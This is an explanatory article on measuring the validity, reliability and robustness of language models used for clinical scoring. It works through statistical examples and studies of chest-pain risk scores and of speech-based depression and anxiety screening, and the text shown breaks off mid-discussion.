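# Validity, Reliability and Robustness as Separate Tests for Language Models in Clinical Assessment

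## What validity, reliability and robustness mean for a clinical score

Validity concerns whether a score means what its users take it to mean. Reliability concerns how much of the score is error, and robustness concerns whether the score stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Psychologists developed the first two ideas for exams, questionnaires and human raters. These ideas now matter for large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece) because researchers and companies are trying these models as clinical instruments to score depression, grade cardiac risk, rate psychiatric symptoms or sort patients by urgency. A model can do well on one property and badly on another, so a good result on one does not establish the others.

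Ruth Hale, an invented 52-year-old patient, talks to a nurse for twenty minutes about her sleep, appetite and work. Software turns the recording into text. The clinic asks a language model to estimate her PHQ-9 score from the text, and the model returns 14. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and 10 is a common cut-off for probable depression.

Validity is whether 14 is the right score. Ruth filled in the actual questionnaire the same morning and scored 17, so the estimate is three points low, though on the correct side of the cut-off. Reliability is whether the score stays the same when the clinic sends the identical text again, which may return 14, 12 or 9. Robustness is whether the score stays the same when the text changes in a way that should make no difference, such as the transcription software writing "I am" where Ruth said "I'm", or the nurse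 adding that she came by bus. If such a change turns 14 into 9, something other than depression has affected the score.

### Validity and the criterion

The standard definition of validity comes from the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two other bodies in psychology and educational measurement. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. AERA calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. An estimate that is good enough to decide who should see a psychiatrist may be useless for telling whether Ruth's new tablets have helped since last month, and evidence for the first use does not carry over to the second.

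Evidence that a language model's patient scores are valid is usually a match with a criterion, also known as ground truth, which can be a questionnaire result, an expert's rating or a later outcome. This evidence depends on the accuracy of the criterion, which has errors of its own. For example, Ruth might have scored 15 on the questionnaire if she had taken it a day earlier.

Predictive and concurrent validity differ in timing. Predictive validity, strictly, is a match with something that happens later, such as whether Ruth is in hospital six months from now. Concurrent validity is a match with something measured at about the same time, such as this morning's questionnaire. Most language-model studies that report "predictive validity" measured the concurrent kind, an understandable slip because in machine learning to "predict" a value means to produce it from other data, whether or not it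 lies in the future. Although concurrent evidence does not show what will happen to Ruth, it suits a new measure of something clinicians already have an accepted way to measure, which describes an estimated PHQ-9 quite well.

A score can also match its criterion for the wrong reasons. Psychologists use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something the test was not meant to measure. If depressed patients in one data set give shorter answers, a model could produce fairly accurate scores there based on answer length, then misjudge a patient who gives short answers but isn't depressed.

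### Reliability as true score plus error

Classical test theory, the traditional statistical account of measurement error, splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A patient's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the assessment. The name is misleading, because if another model gave Ruth 9 on average, 9 would be her true score on that instrument, however badly depressed she was. The eight-point difference between 9 and her questionnaire result is systematic error, which repetition will not reveal. This error lowers validity but does not affect reliability.

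Reliability is then a fraction, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Koo and Li (2016) give an invented example in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. An X-ray method measures how far six people can bend at one joint of the lower spine. The readings are 28, 20, 24, 18, 26 and 16 degrees; the true values are 28, 20, 20, 22, 22 and 20. Two readings are exactly right, two are four degrees too high and two are four degrees too low. The variance is 9.6 for the true values and 12.8 for the errors, which add up to 22.4. Reliability is the true values' share of that total, 9.6 ÷ 22.4, or 0.43, so measurement error accounts for more than half of the apparent variation between people.

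In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) interpret a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variance in scores reflects real differences and 30% is measurement error. Reliability describes a group. The standard error of measurement, which is the square root of the error variance, is more useful for a single patient because it is in the units of the scale. In the spine example it is about 3.6 degrees. A clinician can compare it with the distance between a patient's score and a cut-off to see whether the patient is safely on one side.

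### Repeatability, reproducibility and robustness

Repeatability and reproducibility describe error from different sources. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of both from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Repeatability is the "closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", which here means the same case, model, settings and prompt (the text a user sends to the model). Reproducibility is agreement when testers deliberately change the conditions but keep the same patient.

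"The same conditions" is a stricter requirement than it sounds. *Intrarater and interrater agreement and reliability of vestibular evoked myogenic potential*, a paper on an electrical test of the balance system, lists the same procedure, examiner, instrument and place, and a short interval between measurements. A clinic that uses a model over the internet controls very little of this beyond the procedure.

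*Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers* splits the error term into a part due to changed conditions and a part due to repetition under fixed conditions. Suppose one wording of the clinic's instruction gives Ruth an average score of 14 and an equally sensible wording gives her 11, while runs (each a model's complete answer to one input) vary by only one point under either wording. Repeatability is then good, but reproducibility is poor. A study that used only one wording could not detect the three-point gap, because the effect of that wording would be included in the true score.

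Shyr and colleagues varied the conditions by prompting for five styles of diagnostic reasoning. They ran ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B a hundred times per prompt on 518 medical licensing questions and 90 real cases of undiagnosed rare disease, which produced 912,000 answers. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy, and Llama kept the meaning of its answers most constant from prompt to prompt. These results call for some caution because the similarity measure compared the overall meaning of whole answers, so two long explanations that differ only in the disease they name could score as much alike. Still, the result fits the theory, in which a consistent answer need not be correct.

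Published papers do not follow this vocabulary, so readers have to check what the researchers varied. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* uses "reproducibility" for identical answers on three repetitions, which the FDA calls repeatability.

Robustness is the stability of scores, or of accuracy, when the input changes in ways that should not affect the answer. It differs only slightly from reproducibility. Rewording the clinic's instruction tests reproducibility, while rewording Ruth's own account tests robustness, though Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language models in psychology, groups equivalent rewordings of both kinds under an older term, parallel-forms reliability. Robustness is harder to test because someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which changes should not matter. For example,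 it is irrelevant to Ruth's mood that she came by bus, but the fact that she has stopped driving may well be relevant. For that reason, a clinical expert audited the reworded questions in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis* (2026) after two automatic checks that the meaning had been preserved. Among the 16 open models tested, extra medical training did not reliably make answers steadier under rewording.

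A model can be consistent in the narrow sense of giving the same answer when a case is repeated, and still lack robustness. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini each gave the same diagnosis every time a case was repeated, but adding irrelevant information to the prompt changed ChatGPT's diagnosis in 30% of cases and Gemini's in 40%.

### Why one model can give two answers

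A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then samples one, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

Suppose that when the model generates Ruth's score, it gives "14" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, the software samples from these probabilities unchanged, so two runs in five put her below the cut-off. At a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. As T falls to 0, the probability of the most likely token rises to 100%, and Ruth gets 14 every time.

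Setting the temperature to 0 hides the uncertainty in the score but doesn't remove it. The probability of a 14 was still not much above one half. Lin makes a related complaint that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least like ordinary use of the model.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments in October 2026, where a deployment is one model reached through one provider's service. Each deployment received the same 70 requests five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement. Twelve deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. Eight rejected the temperature-0 setting, and four others accepted it but ignored it. Claude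 Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at temperature 0 without a reasoning stage, changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 requests in a single day through one service and on none through another.

The remaining variation comes from how servers process requests. They handle many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch affects how the computer rounds its sums. A tiny difference in rounding can tip a near-tie between two tokens. Suzuki showed this with an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own server. With software that removes the effect of batching, repeated answers to the same request were identical to the last character. Without it, the wording changed on 58 of 70 requests and the verdict on 5. The requests concerned glucose-meter paperwork, so these rates should not be expected to carry over to psychiatric interviews, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter. Suzuki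 also found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same verdict in all five runs on a given day, but on one or two requests the verdict changed from the first day to the second, which a one-day check would have missed.

### What the usual statistics measure

Correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If five patients score 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 on the questionnaire and a model gives them 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25, the correlation is 1, even though every estimate is five points too high and the model puts the patient who scored 8 above the cut-off.

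The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares the spread between patients with the spread between repeated ratings of the same patient. Suppose a model scores three patients twice, giving the first 4 and 8, the second 14 and 10, and the third 16 and 20. In the simplest version of the ICC, the estimated true variance is 32 and the error variance is 8, so the ICC is 32 ÷ 40, or 0.80. Now suppose the patients are more alike and score 8 and 12, 14 and 10, and 12 and 16. Each pair still differs by four points, so the error variance is still 8, but the estimated true variance falls to zero, and so does the ICC. An ICC from a mixed population can therefore overstate how reliable a tool will be in a specialist clinic that uses it only on severely ill people.

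The intraclass correlation (ICC) has several versions, which can give very different values for the same data. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six of them to one set of ratings, in which four judges rated six subjects, and got values from 0.17 to 0.91. Part of that range comes from whether the version counts constant differences in level between judges as error, and part from whether it describes one judge's rating or the average of all four. A reported ICC of 0.91 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states which version it used.

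Most people interpret an ICC using the bands that Koo and Li suggest: poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. Koo and Li, more careful than many who cite them, state that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. They ask for at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, and they apply the bands to the whole confidence interval, so an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 counts as "good to excellent".

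Kappa measures agreement on categories and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If a psychiatrist and a model each mark 10 of 100 patients as urgent, and 5 patients are on both lists, they agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 90%. Two raters who each picked 10 patients at random would agree on 82% of cases on average. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

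Sensitivity and specificity use the psychiatrist's judgement as the criterion and separate missed urgent cases from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients that the model catches, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 85 of 90, or 94%. A triage tool that misses half of the urgent patients is dangerous, and the 90% agreement figure does not show this.

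Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, report reliability and validity figures side by side, which is rare, though for school science answers rather than patients. Three models each scored 996 answers three times. DeepSeek was the most consistent, with an ICC of 0.992 for the average of its runs, against 0.977 for GPT. GPT was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 90.9% of the time, against 90.0% for DeepSeek, but that gap is too small to mean much. Two other results are more informative. GPT's runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time, despite its ICC of 0.977. Its accuracy against the official labels was 84.5%, but its kappa was only 0.589, because most answers in the set were wrong and chance agreement was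 therefore high.

### Valid or not, stable or not

Each cell shows three runs of an imaginary model, with Ruth's questionnaire score of 17 as the criterion, to make the combinations easier to tell apart. One patient cannot establish validity, so each cell represents results across many patients like her.

| | Stable: the runs agree | Not stable: the runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid: centred on the criterion** | 16, 17, 18. Any run will do, and Ruth gets an appointment. | 9, 17, 25. The average is exactly right, but a clinic that happened to get the 9 would send her home. |
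| **Not valid: centred elsewhere** | 8, 8, 8. Every run misses her depression, and repeating the test only makes the clinic surer of the mistake. | 3, 8, 13. The average is wrong, and a single run may clear the cut-off by luck. |

The top right cell conflicts with the rule in psychometrics textbooks that reliability is necessary for validity. In Lin's version, no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. Lin gives the example of a thermometer that reads 98.6, 103.2 and 95.1°F for the same healthy person and so cannot detect a fever. Choi and colleagues apply the rule to models that grade text by first testing whether the grades remain stable despite typos, line breaks and synonyms, and comparing a model with human graders only if it passes.

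For a single score the rule is sound. Random error weakens every correlation, and the correlation with a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, which for a reliability of 0.40 means a ceiling of about 0.63. (So the slogan is loose even on its own terms, 0.63 being more than 0.40.)

Averaging several runs can make a score look more reliable than it will be in a clinic that uses a single run. Suppose the true scores in a clinic have a variance of 16 and the errors of a single run have a variance of 24. Reliability is 16 ÷ 40, or 0.40. If researchers average ten runs per patient and the errors are independent, the error variance falls to 2.4, reliability rises to 0.87, and the ceiling on the correlation rises to 0.93. They can then report excellent validity in good faith. But a clinic that runs the tool once per patient gets scores with a reliability of 0.40 and a standard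 error of nearly five points on a 27-point scale. Koo and Li advise anyone who will rely on one measurement to report the reliability of one measurement. Averaging also does not reduce systematic error. Lin points out that a bias absorbed from training data pushes scores in the same direction every time, so the average of ten runs is as biased as a single run.

Averaging over patients can mislead in a similar way, and this is harder to notice because almost every study does it. If a model sorts 1,000 patients into urgent and non-urgent twice and is right about 80% of them each time, its accuracy looks stable. But if the mistakes fall at random in each run, the two runs will disagree on about 320 patients.

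## Chest-pain risk scores: high correlation, different scores for the same patient

Chest pain brings many people to emergency departments, and most of them have nothing seriously wrong. Doctors use short scoring rules to help decide who can go home. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested whether ChatGPT-4 could grade the same risk. Their figures apply only to the version of 25 September 2023, which is long obsolete. But the paper includes the weights behind the scores, which show how a correlation of about 0.9 can coexist with a different score for nearly half the patients.

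### How the two scores work

The TIMI score, developed with data from two drug trials, predicts death, a heart attack or an urgent procedure to restore blood flow within 14 days. It gives one point for each of seven findings: age 65 or over, three or more risk factors for coronary artery disease, known coronary disease, aspirin use in the past week, two or more episodes of severe angina (pain from poor blood flow to the heart) in the past day, changes on the ECG (the heart's electrical trace), and a raised blood marker of heart damage.

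HEART stands for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 intermediate and 7 to 10 high. The items were chosen by expert opinion, without statistical fitting, but they have performed well. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* reports that within six weeks, 0.9% of low-risk, 12% of intermediate-risk and 65% of high-risk patients had a heart attack, had a procedure to open or bypass an artery, or died. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes a later validation on 2,388 Dutch patients, in which 1.7% of the low-risk group had a major cardiac event within six weeks. Scoring 4 instead of 3 therefore often means staying in hospital instead of going home.

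### Five sessions, five scoring rules

Heston and Lewis generated three sets of 10,000 random patients. The first set had the TIMI findings, the second had the HEART items, and the third had 44 findings from the history and physical examination but no test results. They uploaded each file to ChatGPT-4 in five separate chat sessions, asked for a risk score for every patient, and then asked how much weight each finding had carried. They describe the prompt as asking for the risk of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one) on a matching scale, without telling the model to apply the published formula. The model had trouble with the scale, so they switched to scores from 0 to 100 and converted them afterwards.

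The converted scores correlated at 0.898 with TIMI and 0.928 with HEART, but they differed from TIMI in 45% of cases and from HEART in 48%. The averages were close (3.55 against 3.50 for TIMI and 4.92 against 4.99 for HEART), so comparing them would not have revealed these differences.

The same patient got different scores because the model used different weights in each session and applied them to the whole file. The table gives the five sets of weights for the TIMI findings, with the totals for two patients added at the bottom. Patient A has severe angina, ECG changes and a raised marker, and may be having a heart attack now. Patient B is over 65 with several risk factors and known coronary disease, but has none of those three signs.

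| Finding | TIMI | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 65 or over | 1 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Three or more risk factors | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Known coronary disease | 1 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Recent aspirin use | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.70 |
| Severe angina | 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
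| ECG changes | 1 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Raised blood marker | 1 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| **Patient A** | **3** | **3.50** | **2.45** | **2.45** | **4.20** | **2.10** |
| **Patient B** | **3** | **3.15** | **4.20** | **4.20** | **3.15** | **4.20** |

Recent aspirin use lowered a patient's risk score in session 4 and raised it in session 5. Patient A scored twice as high in session 4 as in session 5, and the two sessions ranked the two patients in opposite order. Every weight is a multiple of 0.35, which is 5% of the seven available points, so the model seems to have assigned points in round percentages. The HEART rules also varied, but less. A troponin level more than three times the normal limit was worth between 1.88 and 2.50 points, whereas HEART gives 2.

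Because the rule stayed fixed within a session, the study sampled five scoring rules for each data set, not 50,000 independent judgements. The large files make the figures for those five rules precise, but they help very little in predicting what a sixth session would have produced. With a fixed rule, a clinic could also have had perfect repeatability by saving and reusing one session's weights, but every score would then have depended on whichever rule it happened to save.

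### Why the correlations stayed high

Like the correlation with TIMI, the correlation between sessions was high even though the scores disagreed. Every pair of sessions correlated at 0.815 or more on the TIMI data, and sessions 3 and 5 reached 0.958.

High correlations were almost unavoidable with this data. The average TIMI score of 3.50 fits a simulation in which each finding had an even chance of being present, independently of the rest. In such data, almost any rule that adds up the same seven findings will correlate strongly with the TIMI score. Even a rule that counts only the first five findings in the table, ignoring the ECG and the blood marker, would have a correlation with TIMI of the square root of 5/7, or 0.85. That is about the same as session 4's published 0.851, yet no emergency doctor would use such a rule.

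The 45% figure compares the model with TIMI. The paper doesn't report how often the sessions disagreed with each other on the TIMI patients, but the published weights allow an estimate. Seven yes-or-no findings allow 128 combinations. Adding up each session's weights for all 128 and rounding to whole points gives a 45% rate of disagreement with TIMI, the same as the published rate, so the reconstruction is probably faithful. By this method, two sessions picked at random give a patient different scores about 36% of the time, and even sessions 3 and 5 disagree on 19% of patients. All five sessions agree on only 35% of patients, and about one patient in six gets scores at least two points apart.

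The scores varied most in the middle of the scale. Among patients with a TIMI score of 3, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80, against 0.45 at a TIMI score of 1 and 0.46 at 6, and HEART showed the same pattern. Heston and Lewis took this as a sign that ChatGPT-4 was worse at judging intermediate-risk patients, but unequal weights would also produce this spread. The weights in each session add up to seven, so a patient with no findings scores 0 and a patient with all of them scores 7, whatever the weights are. A patient can have exactly three findings in 35 different ways, and unequal weights give these combinations different totals. The spread is still a clinical problem, because doctors are least sure about intermediate-risk patients and most want help with them.

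### The 44-finding cases

No formula existed for the third data set, so Heston and Lewis compared each session's scores with the average of all five. The correlation was 0.605. Patients with an average score of 4 out of 10 had individual scores from 2 to 9.

Even 0.605 overstates the agreement between sessions, because each session's scores are part of the average. Five unrelated sets of scores with the same mean and spread would each correlate at 0.45 with their average. If the sessions have equal means and spreads, a correlation of 0.605 with the average corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between any two sessions.

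The model also named a likely diagnosis for each patient, which the researchers sorted into cardiovascular, pulmonary, gastrointestinal, musculoskeletal or unknown. All five sessions agreed on the category in 5% of cases, and at least three agreed in 56%. At least two agreed in more than 99%, but five answers chosen at random from the five categories would include a matching pair 96% of the time. Washington State University's press release, *ChatGPT fails at heart risk assessment* (2024), reported that the model returned different assessments for the same cases 44% of the time. This understates the problem, because 44% is the share of cases in which no three sessions agreed, and at least one session differed from the others in 95%.

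### Low-risk patients who were not low risk

Heston and Lewis also published a table of risk groups for HEART. ChatGPT-4 put 2,405 of the 10,000 patients in the low-risk group. Of these, 1,824 were also low risk by HEART and 581, almost a quarter, were not. A doctor who relied on the model to choose patients for discharge would have considered sending those 581 home, even though their HEART scores were too high for discharge. The model made the opposite mistake with 238 patients, who were low risk by HEART and would have stayed in hospital unnecessarily.

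The same table gives a specificity of 93%, which looks much safer because it measures the 581 against all 7,938 patients who were not low risk. The 581 are still a large share of the group that might go home.

These patients were simulated and had no outcomes, but the published event rates allow a rough estimate of the harm. If 0.9% of the 1,824 and 12% of the 581 had an event, the rate in the model's low-risk group would be 3.6%, four times the rate in a true low-risk group. That is probably too high, because many of the 581 must have scored exactly 4 on HEART, the bottom of the intermediate band. But the table counts each patient once despite the five sessions, which suggests that it uses averaged scores. If so, scores from a single session would be less accurate.

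### A formula as the criterion

The study compared ChatGPT-4's scores with the TIMI and HEART formulas, not with patient outcomes, so it did not measure how well ChatGPT-4 predicts heart attacks. A score that differs from TIMI is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Session 4 gave more weight than TIMI does to angina, ECG changes and the blood marker, and that weighting may well predict heart attacks better. Disagreement between sessions does imply a mistake, because nothing about the patient changed. When one session gives Patient A 4.20 and another gives 2.10, at least one of them is wrong about the risk, whatever the criterion.

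The random data gave every finding an even chance, which is rare in real patients, so neither the 45% nor the 36% should be expected in an actual emergency department. Heston and Lewis argue that real data would not change their main finding of inconsistency. It seems that the inconsistency would remain, but its size would change.

*Evaluating the predictive accuracy of ChatGPT in risk stratification for chest pain* (2025) compared ChatGPT 4.0's risk assessments with outcomes for 178 patients who came to an Italian emergency department between March and August 2024. The model received the history and ECG first, then one troponin result, then a second. The probability that it ranked a patient who had a major cardiac event above one who did not was 0.699 with the history and ECG alone, and 0.776 after the second troponin result. The model therefore had some predictive ability, but it still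 graded several patients who had events as non-urgent.

### When the model gets the rule

Safranek, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated HEART score determination via ChatGPT*, got a far better result from GPT-4 on the same HEART score. Physicians wrote 24 clinical notes about four invented patients. The researchers asked the model for the history, ECG and risk-factor items in three separate prompts, told it to reason step by step, and repeated every prompt 25 times per patient. They left out age and troponin, which need no interpretation, and added up the items themselves. With the final prompts, every total that could be calculated from GPT-4's answers fell in the correct risk group, compared with 81.5% for the older GPT-3.5.

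This fits the explanation from the weights, because Safranek and colleagues supplied the scoring rule and the model had no opportunity to make up a new one. But a hundred runs on four patients show only how the model scores those four, and the researchers had spent three rounds improving the prompts on them. GPT-4's individual items were still off by an average of 0.10 points on their 0-to-2 scale, but the risk groups are wide, so such an error changes the group only for a patient near a boundary. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review by Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), includes this favourable study but not the unfavourable one, because its literature search ended two days before Heston and Lewis published theirs.

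Doctors are not perfectly consistent at this task either. In a 2021 study by Soares and colleagues, summarised by EMOttawa Blog, emergency physicians and researchers scored the same 336 patients on HEART and agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Most differences were a single point, according to JournalFeed, but they tended to fall between 3 and 4, where they matter most. This is a fair comparison for a model that reads notes, as in Safranek's study, but it does not excuse the results of Heston and Lewis, because their patients were presented as ready-coded findings that a spreadsheet would have scored identically every time.

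### The same question in 2026

The closest follow-up on a recent model is Heston and Hwang (2026), *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 between June and August 2026 on a different score, which estimates the probability of a blood clot in the lung. Heston and Hwang first listed the score's components without naming the score and asked for weights. Claude returned the exact published weights in all 20 attempts, in contrast to the five rules of 2023.

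They then described each of the 384 possible patients in a separate request and asked for a one-word rating of low, intermediate or high. Between two identical runs, 27% of patients changed category under one wording and 23% under another. When the prompt stated every finding as present or absent, agreement with the Geneva score averaged 42%, and the model rated 24% of the score's high-risk patients as low risk. When the prompt listed only the findings that were present, agreement averaged 63%, and the model rated 1.4% of the high-risk patients as low risk.

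The 2023 scores varied because different sessions used different rules, though each session applied its own rule consistently. Claude had learned the Geneva rule but applied it inconsistently. When it showed its working and stated a Geneva total, the total was correct 53% of the time under the first wording and 92% under the second. In 2% to 3% of the relevant comparisons, adding a risk factor to a patient lowered the category, which cannot happen if all the weights are positive. The researchers never told Claude to use the Geneva score, and most of its answers gave a category without showing a calculation, so the study does not establish how well it would have done if asked to compute the score step by step.

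One remedy is to have the model read the notes and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. In *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on patient records from a German heart centre. As the title indicates, the pipeline's scores were better than those physicians had documented. Fixed code removes the variation in weights and sums, but it cannot correct a finding that the model misreads. If the model reads the same note differently on two occasions, the code will produce two different scores.

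Better evidence on HEART itself should come in 2027. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026) describes a plan to have GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 600 chest-pain patients in Istanbul from their Turkish notes. The trial will compare the scores with an expert consensus and with cardiac events over the following 30 days. Both models will run at temperature 0, and none of the listed outcomes involves scoring the same patient twice.

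## Depression and anxiety scores estimated from speech: stability, validity and transcription errors

A minute or two of ordinary talk may contain signs of depression or anxiety, and a language model could in principle turn them into a score without a questionnaire. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 111 people in Scotland in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*. Most studies of this kind measure only how well the scores match a questionnaire. This one also had each model score every speaker three times from each of four transcripts, so it covers repeatability, validity and robustness in the same people. The most repeatable of the three models did not give the most valid scores, and the least repeatable model's reported results were better than a clinic would get by running it once.

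### The speakers and the questionnaire

The recordings come from PsyVoiD, a collection made in Scotland during the COVID-19 lockdown. Seventy women and 41 men, with a median age of 62, recorded themselves at home describing their daily lives. They spoke for a minute or two, averaging 152 words. Thirty-four reported a history of depression, though they were not necessarily depressed at the time of recording.

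Each speaker filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, or HADS, on the same day. Because this questionnaire was the criterion, the study measured concurrent validity, although it uses the term "predictive validity". *The Hospital Anxiety And Depression Scale* (Snaith, 2003) describes how Snaith's team designed the questionnaire for patients in general hospital clinics. Seven questions concern anxiety and seven concern depression, all about the past week. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, so the separate anxiety and depression scores range from 0 to 21. Scores up to 7 are in the normal range, 8 to 10 suggests a possible disorder, and 11 or more indicates a probable one. Five of the seven depression questions ask about loss of pleasure. The questionnaire leaves out tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite because physical illness also causes them.

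Snaith stressed that a questionnaire like this is valid only for screening and that a diagnosis needs a clinical examination. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale Depression subscale (HADS-D)*, compared the subscale with diagnostic interviews in people with physical illnesses. In the 57 studies that used the interviews closest to ordinary clinical diagnosis, a cut-off of 8 caught 74% of people with major depression and cleared 84% of the rest. A cut-off of 11 caught 44% and cleared 95%. For anxiety, *The hospital anxiety and depression rating scale*, a study in general practice, found that a cut-off of 8 caught 89% of people with generalised anxiety disorder and cleared 75% of those without it. A model that reproduced every HADS score exactly would make the same errors.

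Most of the Scottish speakers were well. The group averaged 6.7 for anxiety and 5.0 for depression, and relatively few speakers reached 11. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would score severely ill people. Loweimi and colleagues also report no sensitivity or specificity at the cut-offs, so readers cannot tell how many high-scoring speakers a model would have missed.

### Three models and four transcripts

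*Zero-Shot Speech-Based Depression and Anxiety Assessment with LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2025), an earlier study of the same recordings, compared eight models on human and automatic transcripts. According to the 2026 paper, correlations with HADS in this and a related study ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. Neither study examined whether a model would give the same speaker the same score again.

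The researchers used three of the eight models in the 2026 study: Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three are small open models from 2024 that a hospital could run on its own computers without sending recordings elsewhere. Much stronger models have since come out, and the figures below apply only to these three.

The models take text as input, so the speech has to be transcribed first. The researchers tested each model on a human transcript and on three automatic ones, made with the large, medium and small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program. The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the human transcript. The rates were 8.6%, 9.3% and 10.1%, or about 13 to 15 errors in an average recording. Nearly half of the errors were missing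 words, and Whisper tends to leave out hesitations such as "erm".

These error rates are approximate. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026), a companion study of the same 111 speakers, reports rates of 9.2%, 10.0% and 13.1% for the same three versions of Whisper. The small version's rate differs by three percentage points between the two papers, more than the gap between the best and worst rates in the HADS study.

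The researchers prompted each model to act as a clinical psychologist and linguist, look for signs of anxiety and depression, note hesitations and how often they occurred, estimate both HADS scores, and list the words in the transcript that had influenced each score. The researchers set the temperature to about 0.7, a common default, to see the variation that a clinic would see. Running each of the three models three times on four transcripts of each speaker took 3,996 requests. Whisper transcribed each recording once per version, so each model received the same text in all three runs, including any mistakes.

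### Scores from run to run

Loweimi and colleagues measured agreement between runs with a form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that estimates the reliability of a single run and ignores constant differences between runs. On every transcript and both scales, Gemma's ICC was between 0.947 and 0.964, and Phi-4's was between 0.890 and 0.925. Transcription errors barely affected either model's repeatability.

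Llama did much worse. Its ICC on the human transcripts was 0.753 for anxiety and 0.818 for depression, but on the transcripts from the small Whisper it was 0.358 and 0.381. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 0.82 to 0.36, which pairs a depression figure with an anxiety figure, but the fall on either scale is about as large.)

For a single patient, the standard error is easier to interpret. The paper does not give the spread of each model's scores. If it was 4 points, a little less than the spread of the actual depression scores, then one Llama run on the worst transcript had a standard error of about 3 points, and Gemma's was less than 1 point. The borderline band on HADS covers only scores of 8 to 10, so a 3-point error can easily move someone from normal to borderline, or from borderline to probable depression.

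The transcription errors were the same in every run, so it is unclear why they should make Llama less repeatable. Loweimi and colleagues suggest that the errors amplify the randomness in the model's output, which may be right, but they did not test it. The errors may also have made Llama's scores differ less between speakers, which would have lowered the ICC even if the scores varied no more between runs than before.

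Unusable answers could also have contributed. The prompt asked for the scores in a fixed computer-readable format, but the researchers did not force the models to follow it, and they don't report how many answers failed. In the companion study, which used a similar prompt to estimate psychological well-being, a model called DeepSeek-Llama almost certainly produced usable scores for only three of the 111 speakers. Its rank correlation of 0.500 was the highest in the study, but the p-value was 0.667. That is exactly the p-value a correlation of 0.500 would have in three people; in 111 people, it would be far below 0.001. The model's published mean of 82.0, median of 90, range of 53 to 103 and standard deviation of 21.2 are also exactly what three scores of 53, 90 and 103 would give. Loweimi and colleagues warn that the correlation is not significant, but they treat it as a result from the full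 sample.

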